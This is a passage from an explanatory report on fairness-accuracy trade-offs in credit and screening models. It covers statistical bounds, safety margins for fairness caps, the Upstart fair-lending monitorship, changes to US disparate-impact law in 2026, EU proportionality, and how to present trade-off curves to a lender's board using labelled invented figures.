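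They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and Jigsaw (a collection of online comments), with three fairness criteria for each. The extra models moved the bottom edge for only two of the 12 curves. The curves varied a lot in shape. Near-perfect fairness was much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS, and on CelebA the gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%.

The band also separated good fairness methods from poor ones. About 45% of the results from adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict each person's group, fell above the band, compared with 14% from a linear penalty like those discussed earlier and only 3% from a method that smoothly estimates the distribution of scores. Almost no results fell below the band. The single network's results all fell inside it, as expected, because the band was drawn around them.

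The 95% guarantee applies to one point at a time. Across a whole curve, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is higher, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the owner looks at the whole band before picking a point. The method also needs calibration data that it can't use for training, which is a substantial loss when one group has only 200 people.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the best trade-off that any classifier could achieve, using only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. The method sets thresholds on one part of the data and measures error and unfairness on another. Its ideal classifier has access to each person's group, so a model without that information may fall short of the curve however well it is trained. Theoretical limits can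 also be out of reach in practice, as Taufiq and colleagues found when none of the methods they tried on the Adult dataset reached a limit from earlier research.

### Which group bears the estimation error?

Even an owner who knows exactly which trade-off it wants will miss it slightly, because it has to estimate the model from limited data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, a paper they revised in October 2026, study this for a linear model that two groups share. For them, unfairness is the difference between the groups' mean squared errors, not a gap between predictions. They move along the curve by minimising

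q × (error in group 1) + (1 − q) × (error in group 2),

where q is the weight the owner gives to group 1.

A small example shows their main finding. Suppose the model multiplies one feature by a slope, and the best slope is 1 for group 1 and 3 for group 2. The average of the feature's square is 1 in both groups, and the owner weights the groups equally. The ideal shared slope is then 2, but the owner, working from limited data, estimates 2.1.

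| Slope (invented figures) | Added error, group 1 | Added error, group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (ideal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 (estimated) | 1.21 | 0.81 | 1.01 |

The average error hardly changes, because it is flat at its minimum. Neither group's error is at its minimum there, so group 1 loses 0.21 and group 2 gains 0.19. An owner who watched only the average would miss these changes. Another sample might have given a slope of 1.9 and reversed which group gained and which lost. Fallah and colleagues prove, for a simple case in which the owner knows how the features vary, that with enough data each group has close to an even chance of ending up better off than the owner intended.

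Estimation error can still hurt one group more than the other when results are averaged over many samples. In simulations with 15 features and 30 records per group, errors rose more for the group with more widely spread features, because a mistake in a coefficient changes predictions more when feature values are large. When both groups had the same spread but one had 50 records and the other 30, their errors rose by about the same amount. So having fewer records doesn't by itself make a shared model's estimation error worse for a group, although it does make the group's treatment harder to measure. Estimation error affects groups in the same way in logistic regression, at least approximately, when samples are large.

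### How many records to collect from each group

The owner may be able to choose whose outcomes to record. Suppose it already knows how the features vary in each group, as a lender might from application files. If the features are uncorrelated and equally spread within each group, the allocation that minimises Fallah and colleagues' bound on the expected loss is

n₁/n₂ = q/(1 − q) × σ₁/σ₂ × ρ₁/ρ₂,

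where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a group's outcomes and ρ is the spread of its features. If q is 0.75 and the groups are otherwise alike, 1,000 records should split 750 to 250. If outcomes in group 2 are twice as noisy, the split should be 600 to 400.

If the owner also has to estimate the spread of the features, this adds a second source of error, which grows with the square of the difference between the groups' ideal coefficients and is smallest when the sample is split equally. The more the groups differ, the closer the sample should be to an equal split, even if the owner cares more about one group. In the simulations, the best share for group 1 moved from near q towards one half as the groups grew less alike.

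Fallah and colleagues also prove a bound that holds along the whole curve. With high probability, at every q from 0 to 1, the fitted model's two group errors are close to those of the ideal model. For large samples, the distance is at most about

C × [√((d + ln(8/δ))/n₁) + √((d + ln(8/δ))/n₂)],

where d is the number of features and δ is approximately the chance that the bound fails. With 200 and 2,000 records, the smaller group contributes about three quarters of this total. Halving the total takes four times as many records from both groups.

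Because the bound covers every q at once, the owner can look at the curve first and choose q afterwards. But C depends on facts about the population that the owner doesn't know, so the bound shows how fast the error shrinks but not its size in points. The bound also applies to the models' true errors, not the measured ones, so an owner who picks a point on the curve for its measured fairness still needs to check it on new records.

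### Keeping a classifier under a cap

An owner with a firm cap on the gap needs to know how likely its model is to exceed that cap. A model whose measured gap only just meets the cap may well have a true gap above it. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, aim to keep the true gap under the cap in at least 95% of samples. Their method adjusts the decision rule of any finished classifier until the gap on calibration data falls below the cap minus a safety margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

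They compared this with two existing methods under equal opportunity, using 1,000 simulated records for training and 1,000 for calibration. None of the classifiers could use group membership to make a decision. The table summarises 100 repetitions.

| Method and cap | Average gap | Gap exceeded in 5% of runs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin, 8 points | 4.3 points | 9.1 points | 31.2% |
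| Fair plug-in rule, 8 points | 9.7 points | 20.2 points | 27.2% |
| Bias scores, 8 points | 8.2 points | 15.7 points | 27.8% |
| Safety margin, 20 points | 13.1 points | 19.8 points | 25.3% |
| Fair plug-in rule, 20 points | 21.3 points | 30.8 points | 22.1% |
| Bias scores, 20 points | 20.0 points | 27.4 points | 22.4% |

The existing methods came close to the cap on average but went far over it in unlucky samples. The safety margin largely prevented this, but errors rose by three or four per 100 people. At the tighter cap, most of the extra errors probably came from the margin itself, which was about 7 points. The lowest possible error rate was 26.3% at a cap of 8 points and 24.9% at a cap of 11, so lowering the cap by one point added about half a point of error. At that rate, a 7-point margin adds a little over three points. More calibration data would reduce both the margin and the errors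 it adds.

These tests use a smaller margin than the one in Hou and Zhang's proof, which they acknowledge may be too conservative. For a group with 200 people who would repay, the proven margin is more than 13, although a gap can never exceed 1. The evidence that the smaller margin works therefore comes from simulations, in which it slightly missed the 8-point target.

### The cost of not using group membership

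As in linear regression, a classifier that has to infer people's groups from weak clues loses more accuracy for each point of gap it closes. Allowing a safety margin for sampling error therefore loses more accuracy too. The margin adds roughly λ times its size to the error rate, where λ is the extra error per unit of gap closed. Hou and Zhang prove that λ can't exceed 1 when the classifier uses group membership, but can grow in proportion to 1/cap when it doesn't. With a margin of 2 points, a λ of 0.5 adds one point of error and a λ of 5 adds ten. Mistakes in inferring people's groups add further error. In the worst case, with a very tight cap, the classifier may be unable to make useful predictions. Apart from logarithmic factors, no other method can improve on theirs in the worst case.

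With enough data and a fixed λ, a classifier that doesn't use group membership can approach the best possible rule of its kind. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* for Menon and Williamson's rule, which relies on estimated probabilities of repayment and group membership. How much data it needs depends on how hard those probabilities are to estimate and how many people are close to the decision boundary.

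### A ratio that falls below 1

Uncertainty can also reverse a judgement about a single feature. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, use a measure that lenders call information value. The lender sorts applicants into bins by a feature, such as the size of their mortgage, and calculates

Σ (share of repayers in the bin − share of defaulters in the bin) × ln(share of repayers / share of defaulters).

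A high value means the feature separates repayers from defaulters well. The same formula, applied to two demographic groups, measures how well the feature separates those groups. Dividing the first value by the second gives a ratio of performance to fairness cost. To allow for uncertainty, Sudjianto and Burakov subtract a multiple of the standard error from the numerator and add a multiple of the standard error to the denominator.

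Suppose a feature's benefit is 0.30 and its harm to fairness is 0.20, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.02. The ratio of benefit to harm is 1.5. At 99% confidence, we subtract 2.58 standard errors from the benefit and add 2.58 to the harm, which lowers the ratio to (0.30 − 0.077)/(0.20 + 0.052) = 0.88. The ratio for the mortgage feature in their synthetic dataset of 20,000 applicants also fell below 1 at 99% confidence, and they conclude that a lender could no longer be highly confident that the feature's benefit outweighed its harm to fairness.

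That conclusion depends on treating 1 as the break-even point, and there is no obvious reason to value a unit of separation between repayers and defaulters the same as a unit of separation between demographic groups. The adjustment is also stricter than a 99% test of the ratio, because it assumes that both estimates are wrong in the unfavourable direction at once.

### When the applicants change

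All of these intervals and bounds assume that future applicants come from the same population as the records. Lenders often check this with the population stability index, which applies the information value formula to the shares of applicants in each bin before and after deployment. Sudjianto and Burakov consider the population stable if the index is below 0.02 and recalibrate the model if it is above 0.10. The industry's usual rule of thumb is looser, with values below 0.10 indicating a stable population and values above 0.25 a significant shift.

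The index can miss a large change in a small group. Suppose 30% of applicants in each group have low incomes, 40% middle and 30% high. After deployment, the smaller group's shares change to 50%, 40% and 10%, while the larger group's stay the same.

| Applicants (invented figures) | Stability index |
|---|---|
| Smaller group (200) | 0.32 |
| Larger group (2,000) | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.002 |

The population looks stable in the overall figure, even though the smaller group has changed enough to make the original estimate of the gap useless. A lender that tracks drift should therefore calculate the index separately for each group.

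Even then, the index covers only the features. In a recession, applicants with the same incomes and debts may become more likely to default, which changes the model's accuracy without changing the index. The lender can measure its new decision gap as soon as it starts making decisions, but it can't measure accuracy until approved borrowers have had time to repay or default.

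## How much accuracy loss does discrimination law accept?

No US court or agency has said how much accuracy a lender must give up to treat two groups more alike. In claims of unintentional discrimination, courts compare the lender's model with alternatives that cause less disparity and judge whether any would serve the business well enough. An attempt to express that judgement as a number, in a three-year review of the online lending platform Upstart, ended in deadlock. The courts' test was removed from the main federal regulation on credit discrimination in July 2026, but it remains in housing and employment law and in some states.

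### Three steps

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, from disparate impact. A business can be liable for disparate impact if a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without good reason, whatever the business intended. Three federal statutes matter most: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employment, the Fair Housing Act for housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe the analysis that courts have broadly followed under all three:

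1. The plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity.
2. The business shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, often called business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

The invented lender from the first section approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.71, below the regulators' 80% benchmark. The lender would reply that its model predicts repayment. The plaintiff might then point to the mild model on the lender's trade-off curve, which reduces the approval gap from 20 points to 12 and accuracy from 80% to 79%. Whether the mild model counts as an alternative depends on how much accuracy a court would require the lender to give up. Zafar and colleagues designed their cap on loss with this kind of test in mind.

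Legal authorities describe the acceptable loss of accuracy only in words. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court said less discriminatory alternatives must be "equally effective", and Congress overrode the decision two years later. Bank examiners have used the phrase "approximately equally effective". The US housing department rejected "equally effective" in 2013 and required only that the alternative serve the business's interests. The law firm Relman Colfax reviewed these standards in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) and found no concrete threshold from any court or agency.

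Some cases suggest that a business may have to bear some cost to avoid discrimination. Black and colleagues cite *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an early employment case in which an appeals court held that saving administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. They also cite actions against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, in which the federal credit regulator identified alternatives that would have reduced interest revenue. Some lenders set their own limits on accuracy loss. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that tolerates a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure before it rebuilds a model, and so tolerates the same drop in a fairer alternative.

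### Many models with the same accuracy

A model may become fairer without losing any accuracy. Suppose ten people apply for loans, five from group A and five from group B, and three in each group would repay. A model that is 80% accurate gets two people wrong, and those two could be any of 45 pairs. If its two errors are approving both defaulters in group A, it approves 100% of A and 60% of B. If its errors are approving one defaulter in each group, it approves 80% of both. The gap in approval rates falls from 40 percentage points to zero, and accuracy stays the same.

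Researchers call this model multiplicity, meaning that many models can be about equally accurate but make different decisions about particular people. It doesn't contradict the trade-off curve, because loss can rise while the number of correct decisions stays the same. A lender has more such models to choose from when its model makes many mistakes, because there are more errors to redistribute. Black and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate model with less disparity almost always exists, though they don't claim the reduction will be large.

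### Who should do the searching?

Black and colleagues argue that a business should have to search for such models before it deploys one that causes a disparity. They reason that it makes little sense to call a model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. The business is also much better placed to search than a plaintiff, who may have neither the data nor the means to retrain the model. The business has the data, and its developers already train many versions to find the most accurate, so they could record each version's disparity with little extra work.

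Their proposal would require a business to conduct the search as part of proving business necessity. The business would have to collect or infer people's group membership, measure disparities, document when and why it stopped searching, and have a process for adopting what it found. It should spend more on the search when the disparity is more severe. A plaintiff could still win by finding a model the business had missed.

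The history gives them some support. In the early 1970s, several appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said it was for the plaintiff to show an alternative, and Congress later wrote that approach into Title VII. Black and colleagues contend that the decision let plaintiffs win by showing an alternative themselves, but did not relieve employers of the earlier requirement. The housing department took the opposite view in 2013, when it required plaintiffs to prove that an alternative existed so that neither side would have to prove a negative.

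### What a search can find

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that measured accuracy and disparity are not enough to determine whether a model is a real alternative. The paper describes a rule that approves only the people in the lender's old records who repaid, but approves everyone who applied after the model went into use. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no decision gap among the later applicants, but no lender could use it. Such a rule exists whenever no two applicants are identical. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court could reasonably expect to be at least as accurate on new people, with a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to consider, for example, whether a complicated model had memorised the data.

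They also work out when a trade-off becomes unavoidable. Let a model's utility be the share of repayers it approves minus k times the share of defaulters it approves, where k sets how much approving defaulters matters. If group 1 repays more often, a rule with no decision gap and at least the same utility exists exactly when the model's utility is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, k n₂/n₋) × (difference in repayment rates).

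Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters. For the invented lender, ranking models by utility with k = 2/3 is the same as ranking them by accuracy, and the threshold is 90% accuracy. Its model is only 80% accurate, so some set of decisions would be at least as accurate and have no gap. A model with 95% accuracy would have a gap of at least 10 points.

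This refutes the claim that differing repayment rates alone make a disparity unavoidable. But it doesn't give the lender a better model, because the theorem allows decisions that would require knowing in advance who will repay.

A lender might also object that finding a less discriminatory rule is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even for a lender that knows how likely each type of applicant is to repay and how common each type is in each group. Approving or refusing each type changes accuracy and the gap by fixed amounts, so the problem resembles choosing numbers from a list to reach an exact total. However, an efficient method can get as close to the smallest gap as the lender likes. If trivial improvements don't count legally, the difficulty is a weak excuse, although real lenders have to estimate what the proof assumes they know.

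Laufer and colleagues then retrained ordinary models on resampled data or with different random seeds, chose the model with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested it on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate on the Adult data.

| Model and search | Change in decision gap | Change in utility | How often the search picked the model with the smallest gap on new data |
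|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant, while utility fell significantly only for logistic regression. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, where the gap was already small, the search did not reduce it significantly.

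The last column matters in court because Black and colleagues suggest that a fairer model the business found and rejected could be evidence against it. But a business that searched honestly with random forests would usually have rejected a model that later proved fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing businesses for such rejections. A court could avoid the problem by considering what the business knew when it chose its model.

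### Comparing types of mortgage model

A lender can also compare types of model before adjusting any of them. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compares five types, using US mortgage applications from 2021. The table gives the gaps between white and Black applicants in percentage points.

| Type of model | Equal-opportunity gap | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in how often positive predictions were right |
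|---|---|---|---|
| K-nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Single decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest had the highest median accuracy, just above 67%, but logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours were also relatively accurate and had much smaller gaps on the first two measures. The random forest did best on the third. Samad and colleagues describe the direction of some gaps inconsistently, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than their directions.

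The study is weak evidence about lending losses. The public data contain no defaults, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved loan was repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted. Their models therefore predicted earlier lenders' decisions, so correcting an unfair refusal would have lowered a model's measured accuracy. The results do show that a quick comparison of model types can reveal large differences in disparity before a lender begins a more demanding search.

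### The Upstart dispute

Upstart approves and prices consumer loans with a machine-learning model that uses data on applicants' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that using this data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. The two groups and Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor.

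The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, the threshold below which it looked more closely. It then searched for alternative models by removing inputs and changing training settings. It compared their accuracy using Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment. The score is confidential, so outsiders cannot convert its points into a percentage rise in loss.

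The existing model's average error, measured on five held-out parts of the data, had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor proposed that any alternative whose average error was at most 10 points higher should count as serving Upstart's needs. It reported two alternatives in detail.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
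| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 90% for every group tested |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The last two rows assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. Model 2 did as well as the existing model when judged only on predicting default. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its system before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the method instead.

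The parties therefore disagreed over how much accuracy loss to tolerate in future models, not over whether to adopt Model 2. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* describes the dispute as being over a model the monitor proposed, but the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), makes clear that it concerned the test for comparable accuracy. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly and measure the uncertainty in the difference between them. It did not propose an acceptable loss in points, so in practice it would tolerate only differences too small for its test to detect. Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that the monitor's approach would compromise its models.

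Upstart had the better method for finding out whether one model is less accurate, because testing both on the same people removes much of the noise. If a recession added 10 points to both models' errors, for example, Model 2 would still be 4.8 points worse. The monitor's rule doesn't account for this advantage. Its tolerance also depends on how much testing Upstart does. With 15 held-out parts instead of five, the tolerance would have been about 5 points, although Upstart's business needs would have been the same.

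But the monitor was right that a detectable difference may not matter. In one test, it trained two models on loans from before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor had used later data to choose the fairer model's inputs, which may have affected the result. Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least 1 point before it replaces a model, which suggests it doesn't consider smaller differences worth acting on.

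With enough data, Upstart's test would reject a fairer model over a trivial loss of accuracy. Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt fairer models, but acknowledges that a court could side with Upstart. A tolerance stated in money or additional defaults would avoid the worst problem with both proposals, which is that the tolerated loss shrinks as a lender tests its models on more data.

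### The law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the order directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the disparate impact test that Congress wrote into Title VII remains law.

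Credit law has changed more. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The bureau reasoned that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes, as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

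The change took effect on July 21. Fair housing groups and others had sued in federal court in Washington in May, but Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that the two sides will file arguments into January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

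Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. For now, a plaintiff challenging a model for personal loans, like Upstart's, would have a much weaker federal case.

States can apply their own laws. Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student lender after alleging, among other things, that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*, the models allegedly used default rates at applicants' colleges, which led to worse outcomes for some racial groups. Laufer and colleagues cite January 2025 guidance from New Jersey's attorney general as one example of officials telling businesses to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

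### Proportionality in EU law

The European Union's closest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the business has to prove that it did not discriminate. Black and colleagues want US courts to assign the burden of justification in roughly the same way.

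EU law may also require a business to accept a larger loss. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, while meters elsewhere were within easy reach. The EU's Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to check whether another measure would work as well. If none would, the Bulgarian court still had to decide whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the company's aims. By the same reasoning, a lender might have to use a less accurate model even if no fairer model was as accurate as its own. The EU directive on race discrimination sets no numerical limit on the loss either.

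### The legal risk of separate thresholds

The rules that lose the least accuracy for a given reduction in disparity often use a different threshold for each group, and these rules are also the most likely to be illegal. According to Relman Colfax, a US lender commits disparate treatment, with limited exceptions, if its model uses a protected characteristic or a close proxy for one. A threshold that depended on an applicant's race would probably be disparate treatment too. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex. In the EU, the Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* ruling (2011) ended insurers' use of sex to set individual premiums.

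Special purpose credit programmes once let US lenders use race or sex openly to reach disadvantaged borrowers. Upstart proposed one based on applicants' neighbourhoods during the monitorship. The 2026 rule now bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria for these programmes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026).

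The law is less clear about models that use group membership only in training. Black and colleagues argue that a developer who compares several models' disparities and picks one is not deciding any individual's application by race. They concede that training a model to equalise approval rates may raise legal concerns. Berk and colleagues' penalties work in a similar way. Separate models for each group are much riskier because they also use group membership to produce scores. A lender would usually lose little by avoiding them, since they barely improved most of Berk and colleagues' curves.

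## How should a trade-off curve be shown to the people who decide?

The invented lender's analysts can use their trade-off curve to discard any model that another one beats on both accuracy and the decision gap, which leaves four. But they can't use the curve to decide whether the mild model (79% accurate, with a 12-point gap) is better than the strict one (74% accurate, with no gap). That depends on whether closing the last 12 points of the gap is worth losing 5 points of accuracy, which they can't determine with statistics.

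### Who should choose the point?

Kearns and Roth, who co-wrote the convex framework paper, call choosing a point on the curve a policy decision with no universal answer. They were writing about privacy, where the curve sets accuracy against the protection of personal data, but they want fairness research to reach the same stage. In getAbstract's *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*, an interview with both, Kearns says the stakeholders in each field should also decide which kind of fairness to pursue and whom to protect. Berk took the same view in his survey for criminologists, and Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* quotes him and his coauthors as leaving the trade-offs to stakeholders, "not criminologists, not statisticians, and not computer scientists". Kearns also told Akst, in an interview for the University of Pennsylvania's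 alumni magazine, that people who refuse to look at the trade-off may end up with a model that is worse on both counts.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that analysts make several value judgements before anyone sees a curve. If the records are biased, the accuracy axis partly measures agreement with old discrimination. The fairness axis usually measures equality between groups, although a fair policy may have to treat groups differently for a while to make up for past injustice, as affirmative action tries to do.

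Cooper and Abrams also dislike the phrase "cost of fairness", because it implies that fairness needs to be justified and accuracy doesn't. The lender's analysts could just as well describe a "cost of accuracy", since moving from the strict model to the mild one avoids 100 wrong decisions among 2,000 applicants but opens a 12-point gap.

Since Kearns and Roth would also let stakeholders choose the fairness measure, the disagreement is about accuracy and how early to involve other people. Here the objection is strong, even against the step that looks purely technical. Suppose one model is 78.9% accurate, has a 12-point gap and approves many more people in group B than the mild model. The analysts would discard it because the mild model has the same gap and is slightly more accurate, but a board that cared about the number of loans in group B might have chosen it.

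A lender still has to choose despite this objection, because any model it uses has some combination of accuracy and disparity. Cooper and Abrams themselves recommend that researchers state their value judgements openly and test how the conclusions change under different ones. For the lender, that means asking people about the records and the measures before drawing the curve, then redrawing it under different value judgements.

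### A report for the lender's board

The table below is the kind of report the board could use. The profits are calculated as for the hypothetical bank in the first section, with the lender earning $300 on a repaid loan and losing $700 on a default. The analysts measured the results on applicants they had kept out of the training data.

| Per 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in each group (invented figures) | Unconstrained | Mild | Moderate | Strict |
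|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 400 | 420 | 440 | 520 |
| Profit | $160,000 | $150,000 | $140,000 | $100,000 |
| Decision gap, A minus B (±4 points) | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap, A minus B (±5 points) | +4 | −3 | −6 | −10 |
| Approved in A | 700 | 660 | 640 | 600 |
| Approved in B | 500 | 540 | 560 | 600 |
| Repayers refused in A | 105 | 130 | 145 | 180 |
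| Repayers refused in B | 95 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Defaulters approved in A | 105 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Defaulters approved in B | 95 | 120 | 135 | 180 |
| Extra wrong decisions per point of gap closed since the previous model | – | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

The baseline in the first column is the most accurate model the analysts could fit. If the lender's current model is less accurate, some of the fairer models may improve on it in both accuracy and fairness, and the board should know that before it hears about any trade-off. A useless model, such as one that approves everyone, is also worth including. It would close the gap but lose $200,000.

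The change from the unconstrained model to the mild one can be reported as a loss of one percentage point of accuracy, 5% more mistakes, or 6% less profit. All three figures are correct, so an analyst who wanted to influence the board could pick the one that best supported their preferred choice. Reporting the change in counts and dollars leaves less room for this. However, the profit row covers only the lender's money and leaves out what a refused applicant loses.

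The same problem arises with the gap, so a report that gives a squared penalty should show the gap in percentage points beside it.

The margins in the table apply to each model separately. The board is comparing models, so it also needs margins for the differences between them. If the mild and unconstrained models disagree about only 80 people, the 8-point reduction in the gap has a margin of about 2 points, but the 20 extra mistakes have a margin of 18 and the $10,000 of lost profit has a margin of $9,400. The board can be confident that the mild model is fairer, but much less sure how many extra mistakes it will make or how much profit it will lose.

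The board should see how each model affects fairness measures other than the one it was built to improve. The analysts built these models to narrow the decision gap, but as that gap closes, the equal-opportunity gap reverses. Under the strict model, repayers in group A are 10 points less likely to get a loan than repayers in group B. In Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), Kearns warns that equalising error rates between races may produce a model that discriminates by gender, because its training included no constraint on gender. The board should therefore also see the main gaps by sex and age, even if the constraint concerned only race.

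The last row of the table, which shows the slope, matters most for the decision. Changes in slope are easy to overlook on a smooth curve, and the scale of the axes can make the curve look steep or flat.

The analysts can also test how much the result depends on the records being correct, the kind of check Cooper and Abrams ask for. The strict model approves at least 85 people in group B who are recorded as defaulters and whom the unconstrained model refuses. Suppose 60 of them would really have repaid. The strict model's wrong decisions then fall from 520 to 460, and the unconstrained model's rise from 400 to 460, so the strict model loses no accuracy. The board can ask someone who knows how the lender collected the records whether 60 errors among group B's 500 recorded defaulters is plausible.

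### When the better-off group just does worse

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. A curve that plots accuracy against the gap doesn't show which of these happened. Here are two other ways for the lender to reach the mild model's accuracy and gap.

| Per 1,000 applicants in each group (invented figures) | Unconstrained | Refuse more of A | Approve more of B |
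|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Decision gap | 20 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| Approved in A | 700 | 620 | 700 |
| Approved in B | 500 | 500 | 580 |
| Repayers approved in A | 595 | 545 | 595 |
| Repayers approved in B | 405 | 405 | 435 |
| Total profit | $160,000 | $166,000 | $134,000 |

The two new models would occupy the same point on the curve. Under the first, 80 people in group A lose their loans, including 50 who would have repaid, and nobody in group B gains anything. It is also the more profitable of the two, and even beats the unconstrained model, because the refused applicants were risky enough to lose the lender money on average. A board that saw only accuracy, the gap and profit would probably choose it. (The other model isn't purely good for group B. Of the 80 extra people it approves, 50 default, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have.)

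Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, argue more generally for judging an algorithm by what happens to the people it affects. Their main example is diabetes screening, with survey data on 18,000 American adults. Screening takes time and money, and they assume, following earlier medical research, that it benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. By that rule, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients.

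To equalise these rates at 85%, doctors would have to use thresholds of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. This would close the screening gap, but white patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would undergo screening that does them more harm than good on average, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss screening that would help them.

Equal error rates cause a similar problem. Among patients with diabetes, screening under the single threshold misses 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. With thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, it misses 0.7% of those with diabetes in each group. Part of the gap therefore closes because screening misses more Asian patients who have the disease. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which fairness constraints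 leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

The diabetes case is unusually clear because the same patient bears the burdens of screening and gets its benefits, and because the country could afford to screen everyone. With loans, a default costs the lender money and a refusal denies the applicant an opportunity, so the diabetes example doesn't show that equal approval rates are a mistake. Some people also value a fairness rule for its own sake. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that position as defensible, and mention the worry that using race in medicine encourages false beliefs about biological differences. But someone who values a rule for its own sake still needs to know whom it would harm, which is why the board's report gives approvals and mistakes separately for each group.

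### Do people understand these displays?

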